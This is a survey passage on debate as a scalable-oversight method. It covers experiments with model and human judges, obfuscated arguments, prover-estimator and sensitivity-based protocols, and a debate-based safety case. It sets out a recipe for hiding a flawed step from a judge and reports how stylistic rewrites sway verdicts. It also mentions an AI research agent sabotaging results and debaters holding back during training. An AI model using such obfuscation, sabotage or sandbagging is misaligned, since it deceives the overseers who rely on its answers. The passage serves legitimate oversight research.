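*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of narrowing a debate. The researchers gave pairs of strong models expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept 620 cases in which the two disagreed and one was right. A weaker model was the judge. In ordinary debates, each strong model defended its original answer for up to five turns. In the alternative format, each model looked for the crux, the premise, inference or smaller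 question that explained their disagreement. It could then keep its answer or adopt the other model's.

| What the judge saw | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| A discussion of the crux, with changes of mind allowed | 62.1% |

The judge was usually wrong without help, because the questions were hard and had several possible answers. Once the two strong models had narrowed the choice to two answers, a coin toss would have been right half the time. The debates therefore did not help the judge choose between the two answers.

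Discussing the crux worked better, but mostly because the judge rarely had to choose between opposing answers. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the two strong models ended up agreeing in 607 of 619 discussions, which left only 12 disputes for it to settle. It accepted their shared answer in 605 of the 607. The 62.1% accuracy therefore mainly measures how often two models persuade each other of the right answer. Always following the more accurate model in each pair would have done slightly better, at 64.6%, although a real judge might not know which model that was.

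The benefit also depended on which models took part. Discussing the crux beat debate by 21.3 percentage points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but by only 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With the latter pair, two separate arguments worked better than either format. Stronger judges did slightly better with ordinary debate. Testing whether narrowing itself helps would require making the models identify the crux but keep defending their original answers.

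In Irving and colleagues' 2018 test with handwritten digits, the honest debater won more often when the liar had to name a digit in advance. The test remains a cleaner comparison because only one rule changed. But that rule restricted the liar's claim, and both debaters could still reveal any pixel in reply.

### The advantage of speaking second

Restrictions on replies interact with the order of speaking. A debater who speaks second in every round can answer the latest argument, and nobody answers their last one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether this affects a judge. Four models debated in every pairing on 145 questions of opinion, including moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

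Each pairing had 290 debates. If order made no difference, the second speaker would usually win about 128 to 162 of them. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance could explain. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment shows that the verdicts were biased but not how many were wrong.

Some judges are more sensitive to speaking order than others. In debates about Covid and climate claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first affected GPT-4o's accuracy more than that of Qwen-2.5-7B, a smaller model.

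Rules about what a rebuttal may contain could change how much of an advantage it is to speak last. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The final rebuttals could reinterpret the evidence but not add any, so the second speaker could not end with new evidence that the first had no chance to answer.

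The experiment does not show how much this rule matters, because every debate used it. It also used only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each, so it cannot separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories. Running each story in both orders, with and without the ban on new evidence, would test the effects of both the rule and speaking order.

The ban did not stop debaters from influencing judges by other means. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, add jargon, include logical fallacies or put chosen information first. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, and that side was correct in half of the altered debates. They kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges, so an arbitrary style change would probably have had less effect.

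### Human and model judges compared

The best evidence on whether people and models judge debates equally well comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), which used debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously because of the earlier evidence of a bias towards the second speaker.

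The study included 507 non-experts across five experiments. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows how often judges chose the correct statement before and after reading a debate. The models in the table received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
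| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The only statistically significant changes were the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B. People who questioned a single expert instead of reading a debate did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The human result is less impressive than it looks from the size of the gain. The percentages appear to correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. With so few judges, a final accuracy of 57.6% could be the result of guessing between the two statements. The nine-point difference between these judges and the people who questioned one expert could also be due to chance.

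The results for people and models are not quite comparable either, because most of the models already knew the answer to most questions, so a debate had little to correct. When Carro and colleagues instructed half of the model judges to hold a false belief, accuracy before the debate fell to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 still did not improve. Some weaker models can therefore correct an implanted belief, although an instructed belief may not work like one a person already holds.

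All the debaters had the same instruction to counter the opponent's criticisms, so the differences in the table come from the judges. These differences cannot show whether people or models would benefit more from a rule requiring each reply to attack a single named claim.

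## When nobody can locate the flawed step

In the debate over the bank account, Bob wins because he can work out every balance himself and see where Alice's figures go wrong. But a debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument fails. If the rules let him reply only by naming that step, he has to guess, and he will usually lose.

The trials with physics puzzles ended with this problem unsolved. Barnes and Christiano call an argument *obfuscated* if both debaters know its conclusion is false, a small number of flawed steps make it invalid, and neither debater knows where those steps are. The argument must also be so long that a simple search is unlikely to find a flawed step.

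Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false. If Bob challenges a step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. After 1,000 debates, each with a new random challenge, there is still a 37% chance that none has exposed it. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 debates. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help Bob either, because he has to guess which half contains the flaw about ten times in a row.

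The judge's mistakes can hide the small difference that remains. If she misjudges 1% of steps, a sound argument fails a random check 1% of the time, and Alice's false one fails about 1.1% of the time.

### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. Finding the factors is much harder, and a widely used encryption system depends on that difficulty.

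In Barnes and Christiano's example, Alice says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. She picks a number X and makes two supporting claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X. Both debaters can know that at least one of these supporting claims is false. Barnes and Christiano argue that if Bob could reliably say which, he could factor RSA-2048.

Bob has an easy reply to the example as stated. One of RSA-2048's two prime factors is below its square root and the other is above it, so the second claim must be false if X is below the square root, and the first must be false if X is above it. Alice can fix this by considering only numbers up to the square root, since a number that isn't prime always has a prime factor in that range. She then claims that the lower part of the range contains no factor and that the upper part contains none. Exactly one claim is false,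 and a debater who could always tell which would find the factor after halving the range about 1,000 times.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would defeat debate in practice. Bob might persuade the judge that finding a factor is very hard, so his failure to find one proves little. He could add that the proof behind the primality test is much easier to check, so Alice should be able to find a mistake in it if there is one. But other obfuscated arguments look much more like honest ones.

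### A recipe for hiding the flaw

Barnes and Christiano describe a general way to construct these arguments:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would really support your answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly use it.
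4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Do the same for the claims you have just made, and keep going.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, both know from measurements that a bridge is unsafe, but neither has seen the results of a strength test on its steel. Alice argues that the bridge is safe, claiming first that the steel passed the test and second that if the steel passed, the bridge is safe. If the steel did pass, her second claim is false. If it failed, her first claim is false and her second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Bob therefore knows that one of her claims is false, but he cannot tell which.

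She can split both claims again, using other facts that neither debater knows. In the formal version, each split doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false. After ten splits there are 1,024 claims, and Bob has no reason to suspect any one more than the rest.

Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. The only apparent way to find the flaw was to check every claim.

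### Why Bob cannot just say there is a flaw

Letting Bob say that the argument has a flaw somewhere, without naming it, doesn't solve the problem, because Alice can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. If the judge accepts this reply, every long argument fails, including the correct ones, but if she rejects it, obfuscated arguments succeed. These are the two blanket policies from the surveyors' case, in which every reply wins or none does.

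Checking one step seldom helps the judge decide between the debaters. The step will be correct if the argument is honest and almost always correct if it is obfuscated. In both cases, one debater says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the argument, and the other says it is too high.

Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano mapped less than half of each of two honest arguments about physics, and each map already had about 30 claims. At the ends of the branches, the widest disagreement was over whether a claim was certain or 96% likely. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of such a claim to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

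The judge could require debaters to give the reasoning that convinced them. But an expert often relies on intuitions from earlier problems, and a layperson may be able to follow only a longer argument that avoids those intuitions. Bob may also have good reason to think Alice's approach is suspiciously complicated but be unable to explain why to someone without his experience.

Obfuscation undermines the main theoretical promise of debate. With unlimited computing power, Bob can always find the false step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters' computing power is limited, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters have the resources to verify. If a debater can write out the whole argument and have an automated checker read it, the judge gains little from a debate about part of it.

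### Alice splits the claim and Bob gives probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob, the estimator, can express a general doubt without naming a flawed step. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into subclaims. Bob says how likely they are to be true, and Alice has to say where his estimates are wrong.

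The debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then divides the question into subclaims. An agreed rule says how their truth determines the answer, for example by requiring all of them or most of them to be true.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
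4. A trusted random draw selects a combination using Bob's probabilities, and the agreed rule turns it into a yes or a no. If this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it becomes the one in dispute.
6. In the last round, the human judge's answer replaces the random draw.

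Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If *p* is the probability in dispute and *y* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, Alice's payoff in a round is

*s* × *a* × (*y* − *p*).

Here *a* is 1 if Alice called *p* too low, −1 if she called it too high, and 0 if she called it about right. The stake *s* is 1 in the last round and falls by a factor of *ρ* (rho) for each round before that. She also gets a small initial payment if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

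The middle rounds check that Bob is consistent. If he says the bridge is almost certainly safe, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply it is unsafe, Alice can profit from the difference. Because the stakes rise, catching him later is worth more than anything he gained from earlier false estimates.

Suppose there is one split and *ρ* is 4. The initial payment is then 1/16, the stake in the middle round is 1/4, and the stake in the last round is 1. Alice defends a false answer with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Bob gives her answer a probability of zero. He says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be it, so he gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true.

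The random draw always includes a false step, which matches Bob's estimate of zero, so Alice gains nothing in the middle round. In the last round, she can pick a step and say that Bob's 99.9% estimate for it is too low. She gains 0.001 if the step is true and loses 0.999 if it is false, which averages to zero. If she knew which step was false, she could call Bob's estimate too high and gain 0.999, but she has hidden the flaw from herself as well. She would have earned 1/16 by giving the correct answer.

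### Stable and unstable arguments

Bob can use the same probabilities against an honest argument. If all 1,000 steps are true and he falsely says one is wrong, his estimate for each step is off by only 0.001. Alice can gain no more than that, so Bob does better by lying than by admitting she is right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for honest arguments that are *ρ*-stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε* (epsilon), the combined answer is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. This must hold for every value of *ε*, however the errors in different subclaims are correlated.

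A chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be true is very unstable. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has a 0.001 probability of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong. So *ρ* has to be at least 1,000.

Suppose that a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. Reversing the majority takes at least 17 errors among those 66, so if it were certain to be reversed, their average error probability would be at least about 26%. The argument is stable for *ρ* of about 3.9, so if each study has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most about a 0.4% chance of changing.

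The table compares Alice's payoffs in these examples, with *ρ* set to 4.

| Alice's answer and argument | Bob's play | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, any argument | Honest | 0.0625 |
| False answer, 1,000 steps with a hidden flaw | Honest | 0 |
| Correct answer, 1,000 true steps | Claims one step is false | 0.001 |
| Correct answer, 66 of 99 studies in support | Gives her answer a probability of zero | At least 0.25 |

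Bob has no good way to lie about the studies. If his probabilities imply that most studies do not support the claim, at least one estimate must be off by about 26 percentage points, and Alice can choose that study for the last round. If he gives honest estimates, the random draw contradicts his initial zero and Alice gains 1/4 in the middle round.

The long chain remains unstable overall even when it is broken into halves. Each split has a *ρ* of only 2, but over ten rounds these factors multiply to 1,024. The protocol saves effort only when *ρ* is well below the number of subclaims in each split.

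### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has one part for an honest Alice and another for a dishonest one. The first part assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim raised and that her arguments are *ρ*-stable. She can then secure an average payoff of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ in a debate with *d* levels of splitting, whatever Bob does. The theorem allows these conditions to fail on a small share of questions.

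In the second part, for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has one that keeps her average payoff to at most

*P*/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*.

Here *P* is the share of questions Alice answers correctly, and *η* (eta) is an error that Bob can reduce with more computation. With one split and *ρ* equal to 4, her payoff is at most about 0.031 if she answers only half the questions correctly, compared with 0.0625 if she answers them all correctly. An Alice trained to increase her payoff therefore has a reason to tell the truth.

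The second part does not require stability, so Bob can also win against unstable arguments for false answers. But Alice may lose with an unstable argument for a true answer. She has to find a stable argument instead, if one exists.

In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given others. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability, as in the examples above.

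The corrected theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but training still has to find him, because the procedure that constructs him needs the correct answers. Bob must also be able to use Alice's abilities, so the theorem does not cover a weak Bob facing a much stronger Alice. The guarantee is about average payoffs over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular debate wrong.

The bound on Bob's work also grows eightfold with each subclaim added to a split. That factor passes one billion at ten subclaims, and at 99 no computer could do the work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that each split has a small, fixed number of subclaims. The example with 99 studies illustrates stability, but the theorem does not give a practical way to debate all 99 in one round.

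Beth Barnes raised a more basic objection in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). She admired the technical work but did not think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her reason was that a judge could always avoid obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty in the original examples was accepting honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones. She did not think the protocol solved those examples.

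The objection is right about long chains, since the protocol by design does not protect unstable honest arguments. But the protocol does more than ignore suspicious arguments, because a stable argument can succeed even if Bob disputes it and cannot evaluate all its parts. The protocol's practical value depends on how often true answers have stable arguments, which the theorem does not cover.

### A safety case that depends on stability

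A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. Their case rests on four claims:

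- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
- Further training while the agent is in use keeps that share small.
- The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine the agent working in a data centre with no outside connection. It might work for 12 hours and return something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre.

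Prover-estimator debate supports the first two claims. For the first, a developer must show that good play is possible without giving Bob vastly more computing power than Alice. For the second, the developer compares debate with a hypothetical process that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks human judges about every branch. That process would take far too much work to run, so debate has to reach nearly the same answer by following one branch. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat, because the full process would expose a hidden flaw that a single branch would probably miss.

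The answer also has to stay the same when the probabilities change slightly, which is the stability condition again. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to show that this holds for real research questions, and they leave the space for that evidence blank. They note that instability need not make the system unsafe, because the protocol would give no answer to an unstable question. But a research assistant that gave no answer to most questions would not be very useful.

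The protocol also has no copy questioning. Alice could use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another elsewhere, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg", and a judge who saw only the final subclaim might not notice. Buhl and colleagues hope that later protocols will combine the two methods. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case for an AI system's safety in this way.

They also need evidence that neither debater is holding back during training. If Bob knows a good objection but never tries it, training cannot reward him for using it, and Alice may look more honest than she is.

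### An attempt to train the debaters

Guan and Hou (2026) describe their experiment in *When Debate Fails* as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with models that learn from it. Alice and Bob both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. They debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models stood in for the human judge. Training updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, so that Bob had time to respond to her current strategy.

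Guan and Hou report that the debates consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models either exploited Bob's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed little information. They argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain the failure, because training may be unable to find a good strategy even when one exists in theory.

That gap is real, but the experiment is a weak test of the theorem. Even before training, Bob sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Training used rewards for matching the larger models' verdicts instead of the protocol's payoffs. To represent stability, Guan and Hou took a majority vote over several checks of the final subclaim. Repeating a check can reduce the judge's errors, but it doesn't make the rest of the argument depend less on that subclaim.

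### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), gives Bob a different general reply. Alice states whether each of her subclaims is true or false, and Bob may then object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. A calculation using the agreed rule and Alice's own answers settles the objection, so Bob doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses immediately.

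If the argument passes, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support her claim, when most do not. At least 17 of the 66 must then be wrong, so a random choice among them finds a false one at least 26% of the time. If she says only 50 support it, one false entry could reverse the result, so Bob's chance of finding a false one might be as low as 2%. With the limit set at 4, he can reject that argument without reading any of the papers.

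Bob has shown that the form of Alice's argument would let a small error go unnoticed, so she cannot complain, as she could about the general reply, that he has offered no evidence of a problem. Her conclusion may still be true, but she needs a more robust argument for it.

The sensitivity measure is equivalent to the corrected definition of stability, but the guarantee is stronger than the 2025 protocol's. Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the result holds for every individual question if the judge repeats the debate enough times. In the 2025 protocol, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the result against a dishonest Alice holds only on average.

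Repetition can still take a lot of work. If every round has a sensitivity of 4, Bob's chance of reaching a false subclaim after five rounds may be as low as 1 in 1,024. Checking every branch would take far more work, since five rounds of 99 subclaims lead to about 9.5 billion final questions.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgement comes from answers to questions. If the best available argument has sensitivity *ρ* in each of *d* rounds, reliably finding a flaw takes a number of questions roughly proportional to *ρ*ᵈ. A better protocol would need more information about how the judgements are related, or some other way around this assumption.

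Mathematical proofs may be an exception, because a computer can check them even though they are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and debate only the parts that need human judgement. That would not help with a long chain of legal or scientific judgements in which every step has to be right.
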